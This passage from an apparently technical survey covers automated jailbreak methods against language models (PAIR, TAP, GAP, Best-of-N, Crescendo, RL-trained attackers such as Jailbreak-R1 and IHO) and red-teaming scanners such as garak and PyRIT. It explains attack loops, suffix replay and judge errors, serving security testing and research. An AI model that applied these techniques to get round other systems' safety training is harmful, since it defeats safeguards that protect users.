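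Most of PAIR's successes came at the first or second step of a stream, and in streams of more than 50 steps the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength therefore seems to come from having a language model write 30 different opening attempts, rather than from refining them. In a separate test on Vicuna, leaving out the written assessment lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%, and leaving out the example prompts in the attacker's instructions lowered it to 76%.

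A more capable model is not always a better attacker. In attacks on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for Vicuna itself. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it, and that getting it to answer in the required format was harder.

PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, which makes them hard to filter. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Neither attack had been adapted to evade the filter.

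### TAP and GAP

PAIR's streams never exchange information, and a stream that drifts off topic still uses up queries. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) addressed the second problem with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which arranges the attempts as a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that are no longer requests for the forbidden information before they are sent to the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search stops at the first score of 10 or after ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no discarding.

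Mehrotra and colleagues tested both attacks on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. They also used GPT-4 to determine which attacks had succeeded, then judged the answers themselves without knowing which attack had produced them.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4's verdict | PAIR, GPT-4's verdict | TAP, human verdict | PAIR, human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 56% | 80% | 68% |
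| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 86% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

TAP did better than PAIR whether GPT-4 or the researchers judged the results, but its lead on GPT-4 Turbo was 40 percentage points by GPT-4's judgments and 18 by the researchers'. TAP also usually needed fewer queries, averaging 22.5 on GPT-4 Turbo against PAIR's 47.1. On Claude 3 Opus, however, it averaged 116.2 against PAIR's 55.0, so some of its advantage there may come from a longer search.

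On GPT-4 Turbo, branching raised TAP's success rate more than pruning off-topic prompts did. The rate fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that search up to 40 times per request. When they removed the check for off-topic prompts instead, the rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4, probably because off-topic prompts displaced useful ones from the ten prompts kept each round.

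*Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAP, which shows the attacker model the most successful attempts from every branch and from earlier requests. On GPT-3.5, GAP succeeded on 96% of requests with an average of 10.4 queries, while TAP succeeded on 78% with 26.3. GAP used a much larger attacker model than TAP in that comparison, but it still succeeded on 92% of requests when both used the same one.

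### Random variation and gradual escalation

Two simpler strategies use the target's answers in very different ways.

| Attack | What it takes from each answer | What it sends next |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Only whether to stop | Another random variation of the original request |
| PAIR and TAP | The text and the judge's score | A rewritten prompt in a new conversation |
| Crescendo | The text, which remains in the conversation | A further small step towards the goal |

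*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, an attack that uses no attacker model. A program randomly scrambles letters, changes capitalisation and adds small typing errors, then resends the request until a judge classifies an answer as harmful. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, the rate on Sonnet was 41%. Hughes and colleagues checked every reported success by hand.

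With 500 attempts, Best-of-N's random changes made the attack 3.5 to 22 times as successful as resending the request unchanged. But the prompts that worked weren't reliable, and only about 20% of the answers were harmful when Hughes and colleagues resent them. Best-of-N therefore works mostly by giving an unlikely answer many chances to appear.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

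−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

A curve through the two Sonnet results has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, which gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. In the paper's tests on text, forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts missed the success rate at 10,000 by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

The success rate rises slowly because some requests are far harder than others. In a replication on Llama 3 8B, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) produced 795,000 variations of 159 requests, and an automatic grader counted 26,946 successes, or 3.4%. If every request had that same chance on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, and the overall rate would climb much faster than it does. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the curve isn't an exact power law, because extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law would imply. If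 so, very large attacks would succeed more often than forecast, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the most vulnerable models.

Crescendo, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), starts with a harmless question related to the goal and builds each new question on the target's last reply. No single message has to contain the forbidden request, and the target's own text makes the next step look like a continuation. If the target refuses, the attacker removes that exchange from the conversation and tries a different question.

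In the automated version, an attacker model writes the questions and a judge scores each reply. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a typical set-up that uses the implementation in Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT. The attack succeeds if a score passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fails if none does within eight turns, and it can remove at most two refusals. Russinovich and colleagues reported success rates 29% to 61% higher than those of other attacks, including PAIR, on GPT-4, and 49% to 71% higher on Gemini Pro.

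They also had to add a second judge to check the first, because GPT-4 sometimes wrote that a reply completed the forbidden task but did not mark it as a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its safety rules. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), the judge counted 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on one defended model as successes. Its verdicts did not always fit the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to confirm the weakness.

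### Attackers that learn

PAIR's attacker model starts every request with the same weights, however many requests it has attempted. A trained attacker keeps what it has learned.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The main difficulty was that a beginner almost never succeeds and so gets no reward to learn from. They dealt with this in three stages:

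1. The model imitates 2,000 examples of attack prompts, each with the reasoning behind it.
2. It earns rewards for prompts that keep to the assigned goal and differ from one another. The target plays no part yet.
3. It earns rewards when a judge finds the target's answer harmful, with a bonus for variety. Guo and colleagues first retrained the target on harmful text to make three weakened copies, and the attacker works through them from the weakest to the strongest.

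The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write a group of prompts for the same goal and compares their rewards r:

advantage of prompt i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four prompts succeeds and the rewards are 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. The successful prompt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes prompts like the first more likely. If all four fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the attack model learns nothing from the group. Weakened targets make all-fail groups rarer, but they require a target the attacker can retrain. The trained attack model can then attack closed models through their endpoints.

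Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4o, 47% to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 36% to Claude 3.5, compared with 37.5%, 26% and 21% for TAP. Mehrotra and colleagues reported 94% for TAP on GPT-4o, but with a different set of requests and a different judge.

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), published in June 2026 in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, needs neither worked examples nor weakened targets. Its attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. It produces prompts of only 32 tokens. Training repeats a cycle up to six times:

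1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 harmful requests, or about 256 per request.
2. The target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1.
3. For each request, the program pairs the roughly eight highest-scoring prompts with the eight lowest-scoring ones. It leaves out any pair whose better prompt scored below 0.35.
4. The attacker trains on these pairs until its average score stops improving.

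Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers also use to train chatbots on people's preferences. For a better prompt p⁺ and a worse prompt p⁻, the loss is

L(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π_θ(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the attacker assigns to a prompt, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, π_θ equals π₀ and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of p⁺ and halving that of p⁻ lowers the loss to 0.626. Doubling both leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on how much one probability has changed relative to the other.

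IHO therefore still uses gradients, but to train the attacker. GCG needs the target's weights because it differentiates the target's loss with respect to the prompt. IHO instead differentiates its own loss with respect to θ, the attacker's weights. The target and the judge only determine which prompt in each pair counts as better, so the target can be a hosted model surrounded by filters that have no gradient.

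Six full cycles require about 92,000 queries, or roughly 1,500 per training request. The attacker can be trained on an open model and then used against other models. One test targeted GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose API also screens content. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on an open Qwen model succeeded 92.5% of the time, and one trained on GLM itself succeeded 85.0% of the time. Jailbreak-R1 reached 22.5%. On open models, IHO also beat most other attacks, including GCG. Transfer worked best between models of similar robustness, and an attacker trained on a weakly defended model did poorly against a strongly defended one.

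### What the judge gets wrong

All of these success rates depend on a judge, and in most of the attacks the judge also guides the search. Chao and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' 88% of the time, but it labeled 16% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, mislabeled only 7% of the harmless answers but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false alarms the worse error.

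If an evaluator mistakes a failed attack for a success, it can also end the search too early, and a tester could conclude that a vulnerable model is safe. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's evaluator, GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 but still used GPT-4 for the final verdict. Success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, and the average number of queries fell from 22.5 to 4.4, because GPT-3.5 repeatedly made this mistake.

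More often, false alarms make attacks look stronger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, and people considered only 1,437 of them, about 22%, harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Combining judges didn't help much because they often made the same mistakes. On one small model, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of the attacks tested to the lowest. This problem affects studies that run Best-of-N with only an automatic judge, but it doesn't undermine Hughes and colleagues' figures, which they had checked by hand.

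The 213% overestimate in the IHO paper is an extreme case of the same error. It comes from an attack on a Llama model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers. StrongREJECT put the success rate at 36.7% (22 of 60 requests), but a human check of all 65 answers it had flagged put it at 11.7% (7 of 60). One researcher labelled the answers without knowing which attack or defence had produced each one. The attack was the untrained diffusion model that IHO starts from, so the error can't have come from training on the judge.

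Training can make the problem worse. Suppose that one of IHO's 256 prompts for a request succeeds, and that the judge wrongly gives high scores to 2% of the rest. Training then treats about five false successes as "better" prompts alongside the real one, so the attacker mostly learns to trigger the judge's mistake. In the next cycle, it produces more false successes, and the judge rewards them again.

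IHO's developers chose StrongREJECT partly to limit this. Another judge, Aegis, counted empty answers as successes, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high scores to the gibberish from Circuit Breakers. The developers also rescored their results with HarmBench, a judge they had not used in training. On new requests to the Circuit Breakers model, training raised success from 25% to 72% according to StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% according to HarmBench. On a model with a different defence, latent adversarial training, the gains were similar under the two judges, at 22 and 20 percentage points. Some of the improvement on Circuit Breakers may therefore be specific to StrongREJECT, though HarmBench's higher starting figure also left less room for a gain.

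An attacker can also raise its score without causing the judge to make an outright error. When the developers used IHO to train a PAIR attacker, its average harm score on the Circuit Breakers model rose, but fewer answers passed the threshold of 0.8. They suspect the attacker learned to ask milder questions, which more often produced slightly harmful answers. IHO's success rate also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, it succeeded on every training request for seven of the eight open models and defences and on 98% for the other. At 0.8, its success rate ranged from 35% to 88%.

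*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, five flagged answers have an 83% chance of including a real jailbreak, compared with 30% for one. IHO's developers corrected their results this way, using human labels to estimate the share of real successes. This lowered the success rates, especially on Circuit Breakers, but IHO still clearly outperformed the untrained attack. However, the errors may not be independent, because an attacker that has learned to exploit one of the judge's mistakes will keep exploiting it.

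## Prompt-only scanners: garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

A security team that has to test a chatbot before release can run a scanner instead of building PAIR or TAP from the papers. A scanner sends attack prompts to an endpoint and sorts the answers into passes and failures. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers without a scanner could use libraries such as ART for image classifiers, but depended on code released with research papers for language models. That code often needed a lot of work before it would run on another model. Microsoft's older tool, Counterfit, was a wrapper around the earlier libraries for traditional models.

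Three open-source tools now do much of this work.

| Tool | Owner | Recent version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.18.0, current in early December 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.2.1, current in early December 2026 | MIT |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1, October 25, 2026 | MIT |

The Promptfoo version comes from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compared 16 such tools in November. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo, until then an independent company, and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The deal had not closed then, but according to its repository, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from many providers. They also reported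 130,000 active developers a month, so many companies now test OpenAI's models, and its competitors', with a tool that OpenAI owns.

### How the three tools work

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies. A garak scan has four main parts:

- A **generator** connects garak to the target.
- A **probe** supplies prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness.
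- A **buff**, which is optional, changes the prompts before garak sends them, for example by encoding or translating them.
- A **detector** checks each answer for the failure that the probe is looking for.

A generator can be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial API or an ordinary Python function. According to garak's *Using generators*, the only requirement is that "text goes in and text goes out". ART's white-box attacks, in contrast, required a function that returned gradients. Most garak probes therefore test a model whose weights are on the tester's disk the same way they test one behind a company's endpoint, without using the extra access.

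NVIDIA's garak has more than 190 probes, according to its package page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. They test for jailbreaks, prompt injection, false claims, leaked training data and other faults. Some failures are easy to check. For example, one probe asks the model for code, and its detector checks whether the software packages the model recommends exist, because a criminal could register a missing name and publish malware under it. Other detectors search for telltale phrases or use a trained classifier to recognise toxic text.

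Many probes send a fixed list of prompts, but some adapt, such as garak's atkgen, which uses a second model to write its attacks. For the original version, Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into misbehaving. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tested, at rates ranging from 26.7% on OPT 6.7B to 2.9% on GPT-4 and 1.0% on GPT-3.5. The samples were small, with five exchanges per conversation and either ten or twenty conversations per model (the paper gives both numbers). Developers had also used the same public conversations to make their models safer. garak can retrain the attacker on successful attacks from its own scans to keep it up to date.

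PyRIT is more of a toolkit, with separate parts that testers combine. A *target* receives the prompt, a *converter* alters the prompt before it is sent, an *attack* decides what to send next, and a *scorer* evaluates the answer. A tester can run the same attack with a different converter or target without rewriting it. *PyRIT* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, called the attack component an orchestrator and described both single prompts and long conversations in which a second model keeps sending prompts to the target. PyRIT's TAP attack was contributed from outside Microsoft.

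In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe using PyRIT for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. With PyRIT, they moved from fully manual work to manual work with automated support, and could repeat attacks often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. As the attacker, they could use versions of models like GPT-4 without safety training, which few outsiders have. This avoids a problem Chao and colleagues suspected with GPT-3.5, that safety training made it a worse attacker.

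PyRIT has since added a command-line scanner and a graphical interface. Microsoft's package page, *PyRIT*, lists connections to the main model providers and to complete applications, which the tool can reach over the web or by operating a browser. PyRIT 1.0.0, released in July 2026, included attack techniques taken from garak, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Évaluer*.

Promptfoo has the tester describe the application in a configuration file, and a language model then writes attacks for that application. Webster, in *Promptfoo vs Garak*, gives the example of a personnel chatbot. Promptfoo might send it a request for the salaries of everyone in engineering, or a message that claims to be from the chief executive and demands the records of dismissed staff. A model with no access to personnel files could answer either request safely, so a general list of forbidden requests would not include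 them. According to Webster, teams often run a few of these tests whenever a developer proposes a code change, and a full scan every night.

garak 0.18.0 includes TAP and a probe for agents, although fixed prompts are still a large part of it. Webster, who co-founded Promptfoo, describes garak as a library of static, known attacks that concentrates on single exchanges, which is no longer fair. *Promptfoo vs Garak* is more useful for explaining how the tools differ in purpose, since a general scan and a test written for one application look for different failures.

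All three tools leave the choice of attacks to the person running them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents a competing product from the company Dreadnode, proposes letting an AI agent choose them. The tester describes the objective in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the attack, runs it and writes the report.

### What became of gradient attacks

Gradient attacks survive in these tools, but mostly outside the normal scan.

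| Tool | GCG on a model's weights | Suffixes made earlier |
|---|---|---|
| garak | A probe that is off by default | A probe that is on by default, with 13 stored suffixes |
| PyRIT | A separate, experimental module | The tester can add one with a converter |
| Promptfoo | A strategy that generates suffixes, recommended for research only | Not part of the strategy |

The full GCG probe in garak runs for 500 steps by default and tries 128 candidates at each step, a quarter as many as Zou and colleagues used. Garak's standard settings skip this probe and run GCGCached instead, which needs no gradients because it uses suffixes that someone else computed in advance.

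garak made a similar cut to the random-search jailbreak of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which tuned a suffix by watching log-probabilities. garak's version keeps the hand-written template and drops the search. It therefore works on any endpoint that returns text, but it omits the part that was essential on Llama 2.

PyRIT can run GCG itself. Microsoft's *Generating GCG Suffixes Using Azure Machine Learning* demonstrates this on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a rented GPU with at least 24 GB of memory. Even a five-step run takes 20 to 30 minutes. The tester can then attach the resulting suffix to prompts for any target. The gradient attack runs on one model in a separate job, so the scan of the target is still text-only.

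Promptfoo's page *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* advises against using the attack in routine tests because it requires a lot of computation and only about 2% of the suffixes affect models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. If each suffix had an independent 2% chance of success, 20 of them would have a 33% chance of producing at least one success. The page lists a setting for the number of suffixes but none for choosing the model that supplies the gradients, so testers apparently can't run the attack on the weights of their own model.

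Replaying a stored suffix is a transfer attack, and the substitute model used to create the suffix may be years old. garak's page for GCGCached doesn't name the models that its 13 suffixes came from, so a tester can't judge how closely those models resemble the target. The suffixes are still worth trying because doing so takes almost no effort. If one works, and a person reads the answer and agrees that it is harmful, the target is vulnerable to a string that anyone can download.

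If none of the 13 public suffixes works, the tester has learned very little about whether the model resists GCG. Meade and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues found that suffixes made on one model often fail on others. A developer can also block the 13 suffixes, or train a model to refuse them, without making new ones any harder to find. To learn whether a new model resists GCG, a tester must run GCG on that model, which requires its weights.

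### A scan from configuration to report

The GCGCached probe is small enough to follow all the way through. To run it on a commercial model, a tester stores an API key and types a command that names the provider, the model and the probe:

`garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano --spec probes.suffix.GCGCached`

The probe combines each of its 13 suffixes with two harmful requests, making 26 prompts. Because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, garak collects five answers to each prompt by default, for a total of 130. The probe's main detector, MitigationBypass, checks each answer for signs of a refusal and counts the answer as a failure if it finds none.

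Suppose it flags four answers. The result row then shows 126/130, the word FAIL and a failure rate of 3.1%. The first number is easy to misread: it counts the answers that passed. A single flagged answer is enough for a FAIL. garak also writes a record of every prompt and answer, a "hit log" with only the four failures, and a summary page that can group results by published lists of risks.

The tester needs the hit log to interpret the 3.1%, because the row doesn't show which prompts caused the four failures. Four different prompts may each have worked once in five tries, or one prompt may have worked four times out of five, in which case an attacker who copied it would usually succeed. The log may also show that the model didn't comply and only asked what the strange text at the end of the request meant, a reply that counts as a failure because it contains no refusal.

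Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks* shows a PyRIT run dated December 12, 2025. The test used one harmful request, a converter that appended a GCG suffix generated on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model, and a scorer that used a language model to detect refusals. The target had already refused the plain request. It also refused the version with the suffix, and the report recorded a failed attack after PyRIT retried once.

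The saved report gives the request, the answer, the scorer's reasons and the running time, but not the name of the target model. The example's introduction describes a test on Phi-3-mini, but the code connects to a general chat target whose model depends on the user's settings. A reader of the report therefore can't tell whether the suffix failed on Phi-3-mini, the model it was made for, or failed to transfer to another model, which would be much less surprising.

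### What a clean scan means

NVIDIA's page uses 840/840 as its example of a clean result row. At five answers per prompt, 840 answers would come from 168 prompts. If the answers are independent, a tester can be 95% confident that the average failure rate on those prompts is below about 0.4%.

The evidence about any one prompt is much weaker. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. Many of Best-of-N's successes came long after the fifth attempt. Testers can collect more answers per prompt, but the cost of a scan rises in proportion.

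Repeating the prompts more times also can't show how the model would respond to prompts outside the list. The 0.4% is an average over 168 chosen prompts, and an attacker can write others. MetaSecAlign resisted nearly all fixed injections but almost none of those that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it, so it would have appeared nearly secure in a scan of fixed probes. Such a scan can still catch a known weakness that has returned after an update, or a model deployed without the usual safeguards, and it takes few resources to run.

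Static lists also become less useful as they age. Derczynski and colleagues call this "rot" and compare it to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which researchers kept improving their scores long after the task had stopped being informative. Prompts on the public web can end up in a model's training data, and developers fix the particular failures that a well-known list exposes. Scores improve even as a smaller share of the list resembles current attacks. A model may therefore do better on the same probes a year later without being any harder to attack.

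For these reasons, Derczynski and colleagues argue that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless. They intended the tool for exploration, as one part of an assessment by people who know what the application should refuse. But companies often want a single figure for comparing models, which is easy to get from a scanner.

Even among text-only attacks, the choice of test can change which model looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently and exposed different failures.

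### When a test misses the model

A prompt passes through several layers on its way to a hosted model, and any of them may respond instead of the model. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for Cohere's models with their own tool because the company's API rejected the toxic prompts that atkgen generated. The rejections are evidence about Cohere's filter, but not about what the model would have done with the same request phrased more politely, or how it would behave in a product that reached it without the filter.

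Testing a model through its filter may be enough for someone who wants to protect an application, since the application's users face the same filter. To learn about the model itself, a tester has to get past the filter or remove it. garak can help when the tester controls both the model and the filter. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) notes that garak works with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's filtering software, so a tester can scan the same model with different levels of protection and compare the results.

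Mistakes in connecting a scanner to an application can have the same effect as a filter. Walton (2026), a penetration tester who attacks clients' applications, writes in *LLMHaxor Update* that tools like garak have made it easier to connect to an arbitrary application, but testers still have to keep sessions alive, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. Walton warns that testers who get the message format wrong may not be testing the layer they think they are.

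Suppose that a login expires halfway through a scan and the application answers every later prompt with a request to sign in, without passing the prompt to the model. The sign-in request contains no toxic words and no refusal, so a detector that searches for toxic words records hundreds of passes, and one that searches for refusals records hundreds of failures. Neither result reflects the model's behavior.

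Format errors are harder to spot when the model does reply. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers separate the user's message from the answer. If a tester sends a locally run chat model text without these markers, the model may continue the text as if it were a document. It might then produce harmful text that it would have refused to write in a conversation, or a harmless continuation that passes the test. In either case, the scan has tested the model on a kind of input that the product may never send it.

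A few simple checks catch most of these faults. The tester can send an ordinary question through the same connection before and after the scan, and read a sample of the answers that passed as well as the hits. garak also has two dummy targets, one that returns nothing and one that repeats the prompt. Scanning them shows how each detector scores an empty reply or an echo, so the tester can recognise the same pattern in real results.

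### Comparisons of scanners and attacks

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* compared garak and PyRIT with two other tools, Giskard and CyberSecEval. It found that garak had the widest range, with more than 20 pairs of attack and evaluator, compared with nine for Giskard. According to the paper, garak mainly used string matching to decide whether an attack had worked, while PyRIT and Giskard used language models. PyRIT could also check the accuracy of its own evaluator.

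That difference makes it hard to compare the tools' success rates. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out that a success rate depends on both the model and the rule that labels each answer. Two scanners could send identical prompts, receive identical answers and still report different rates. A company that changes scanners between two releases of its chatbot can't tell from the reports alone whether the chatbot improved.

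A small study presented at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian security conference, dealt with this by having one judge, Llama Guard 3, recheck the results of three attack methods. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 18 harmful requests, three from each of six categories, and 500 rounds per request.

AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to increase the model's attention to the suffix. GPTFuzzer starts with human-written jailbreak templates and has a language model combine, shorten or rephrase them. PAPILLON works similarly but starts with no templates and writes new ones for each request.

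| Method | Access | Requests that succeeded | Time | Queries to the target | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | White-box | 1 of 18 (5.56%) | 6 h 26 min | Not counted | None reported |
| GPTFuzzer | Text-only | 15 of 18 (83.33%) | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | Text-only | 4 of 18 (22.22%) | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | $2.70 |

GPTFuzzer cost about 3 cents per successful request and PAPILLON about 68 cents, because GPTFuzzer tries every new template on all 18 requests, while PAPILLON runs a separate search for each request. These figures cover only the model that wrote the templates and, for PAPILLON, also helped judge the answers. The target ran on the researchers' own GPU, so someone testing a commercial model would also pay for thousands of target queries.

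GPTFuzzer finished first by 11 requests, but PAPILLON beat AttnGCG by only three. Martignago and colleagues caution that with so few requests, one more success or failure could change the ranking, which overstates the uncertainty about first place.

The way successes were counted is a bigger problem. For GPTFuzzer, Llama Guard checked the answers that GPTFuzzer's own judge had flagged until it flagged one too, so a single request could get many chances to pass. PAPILLON submitted only its best attempt per request, and AttnGCG only the answer to its final suffix. Any false alarms by Llama Guard would therefore have helped GPTFuzzer most. Each method also had the same budget of 500 rounds, but a round of AttnGCG takes far more computation than one new template.

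GPTFuzzer's lead probably comes largely from the 25 human-written templates it starts with. Martignago and colleagues give this explanation and suggest that the templates may already work on Llama 3.1 with little change. In the original PAPILLON paper, which used other targets, PAPILLON beat GPTFuzzer. If their explanation is right, old plain-language jailbreaks can still work against a model released after them, and a scanner's stored templates may be more useful than its stored suffixes.

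## How gradient and black-box attacks compare on the same defences

In the Brazilian study, a gradient attack did far worse than two text-only attacks, but the study used only 18 requests and one model with no added defence. Two larger studies attacked defended models both with and without gradients, and the best attacks without gradients did about as well as the gradient attacks or much better. Either access to a model's weights helps little in attacking language models, or current gradient attacks use that access poorly. People deciding whether to give testers the weights need to know which explanation is correct.

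### Four kinds of attack on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as a loop that proposes a prompt, scores the result, selects the best candidates and updates the search. They built four versions of it.

| Attack | Source of new prompts | Defences attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG's token swaps | 1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model that learns from its scores | 4 | 98% to 100% on three of them |
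| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | 8 | 71% to 99% |
| Human | More than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes | The same 8 | Every challenge |

Data Sentinel is the fourth defence in the reinforcement learning row. An attack on it succeeded if it made the model do a different task. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy. The search figures are for MetaSecAlign and seven other defences wrapped around Gemini 2.5 Pro.

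Only one defence, RPO, was tested against both a gradient attack and another method. RPO adds to the prompt a passage optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%, a difference too small to show which method is stronger.

The reinforcement learning attack also used more than the model's text output. Its score on RPO combined a safety classifier's verdict with the perplexity of a target phrase, which measures how improbable the phrase is under the model and can be calculated only from the model's token probabilities. The attack used the same combination against Circuit Breakers and succeeded every time. The search attack received the confidence scores of the detectors it was trying to evade. Some of the best-known results against these defences therefore came from attacks with access to scores,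 and an attacker who saw only text might have done worse.

The search attack and the human competition overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a base model. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 queries in each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

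Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, where the defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, only 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini at low reasoning effort succeeded. At that rate, 1,000 independent submissions would have about a 95% chance of including a success. The results from the 29 scenarios show that an automated text search still misses attacks that people can find. Because several of the models were closed, the results don't show whether gradients would have found those attacks.

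Another test measured how much attackers gain from inside knowledge other than model weights. MELON, a defence for AI agents, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON flags the data as containing an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with MELON's paper and code. With the paper and code, it found injections that took effect only in the first run.

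### Why gradient attacks on text are unreliable

With images, a simple algorithm like PGD breaks most defences far better than a person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that the reverse is true of language models, where skilled people routinely succeed when automated attacks fail. They say gradients are less dependable on text because a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, and because converting the gradient into real tokens often spoils the attack. GCG also needs a lot of tuning.

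Their experiments don't test this claim. They chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so they used a gradient attack in only one of the twelve tests, where it nearly always worked.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* compared GCG with a version of PGD adapted to text. Both attacks used the standard target, an agreeable opening to the model's reply. PGD succeeded more often than GCG on Llama 3 8B (57% to 35%) but less often on Llama 2 7B (17% to 32%). An evaluator who ran only one of the attacks would have judged one of the models to be much more robust than it was.

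### The 2026 comparison

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, which introduced the trained attacker IHO, compared attacks using the same requests and judge. Each attack got 512 answers from the target per request and succeeded if the judge, StrongREJECT, scored any of them above 0.8. The table gives success rates on 60 requests.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
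|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 68% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 83% | 50% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with detector | – | 22% | 10% | 38% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 33% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
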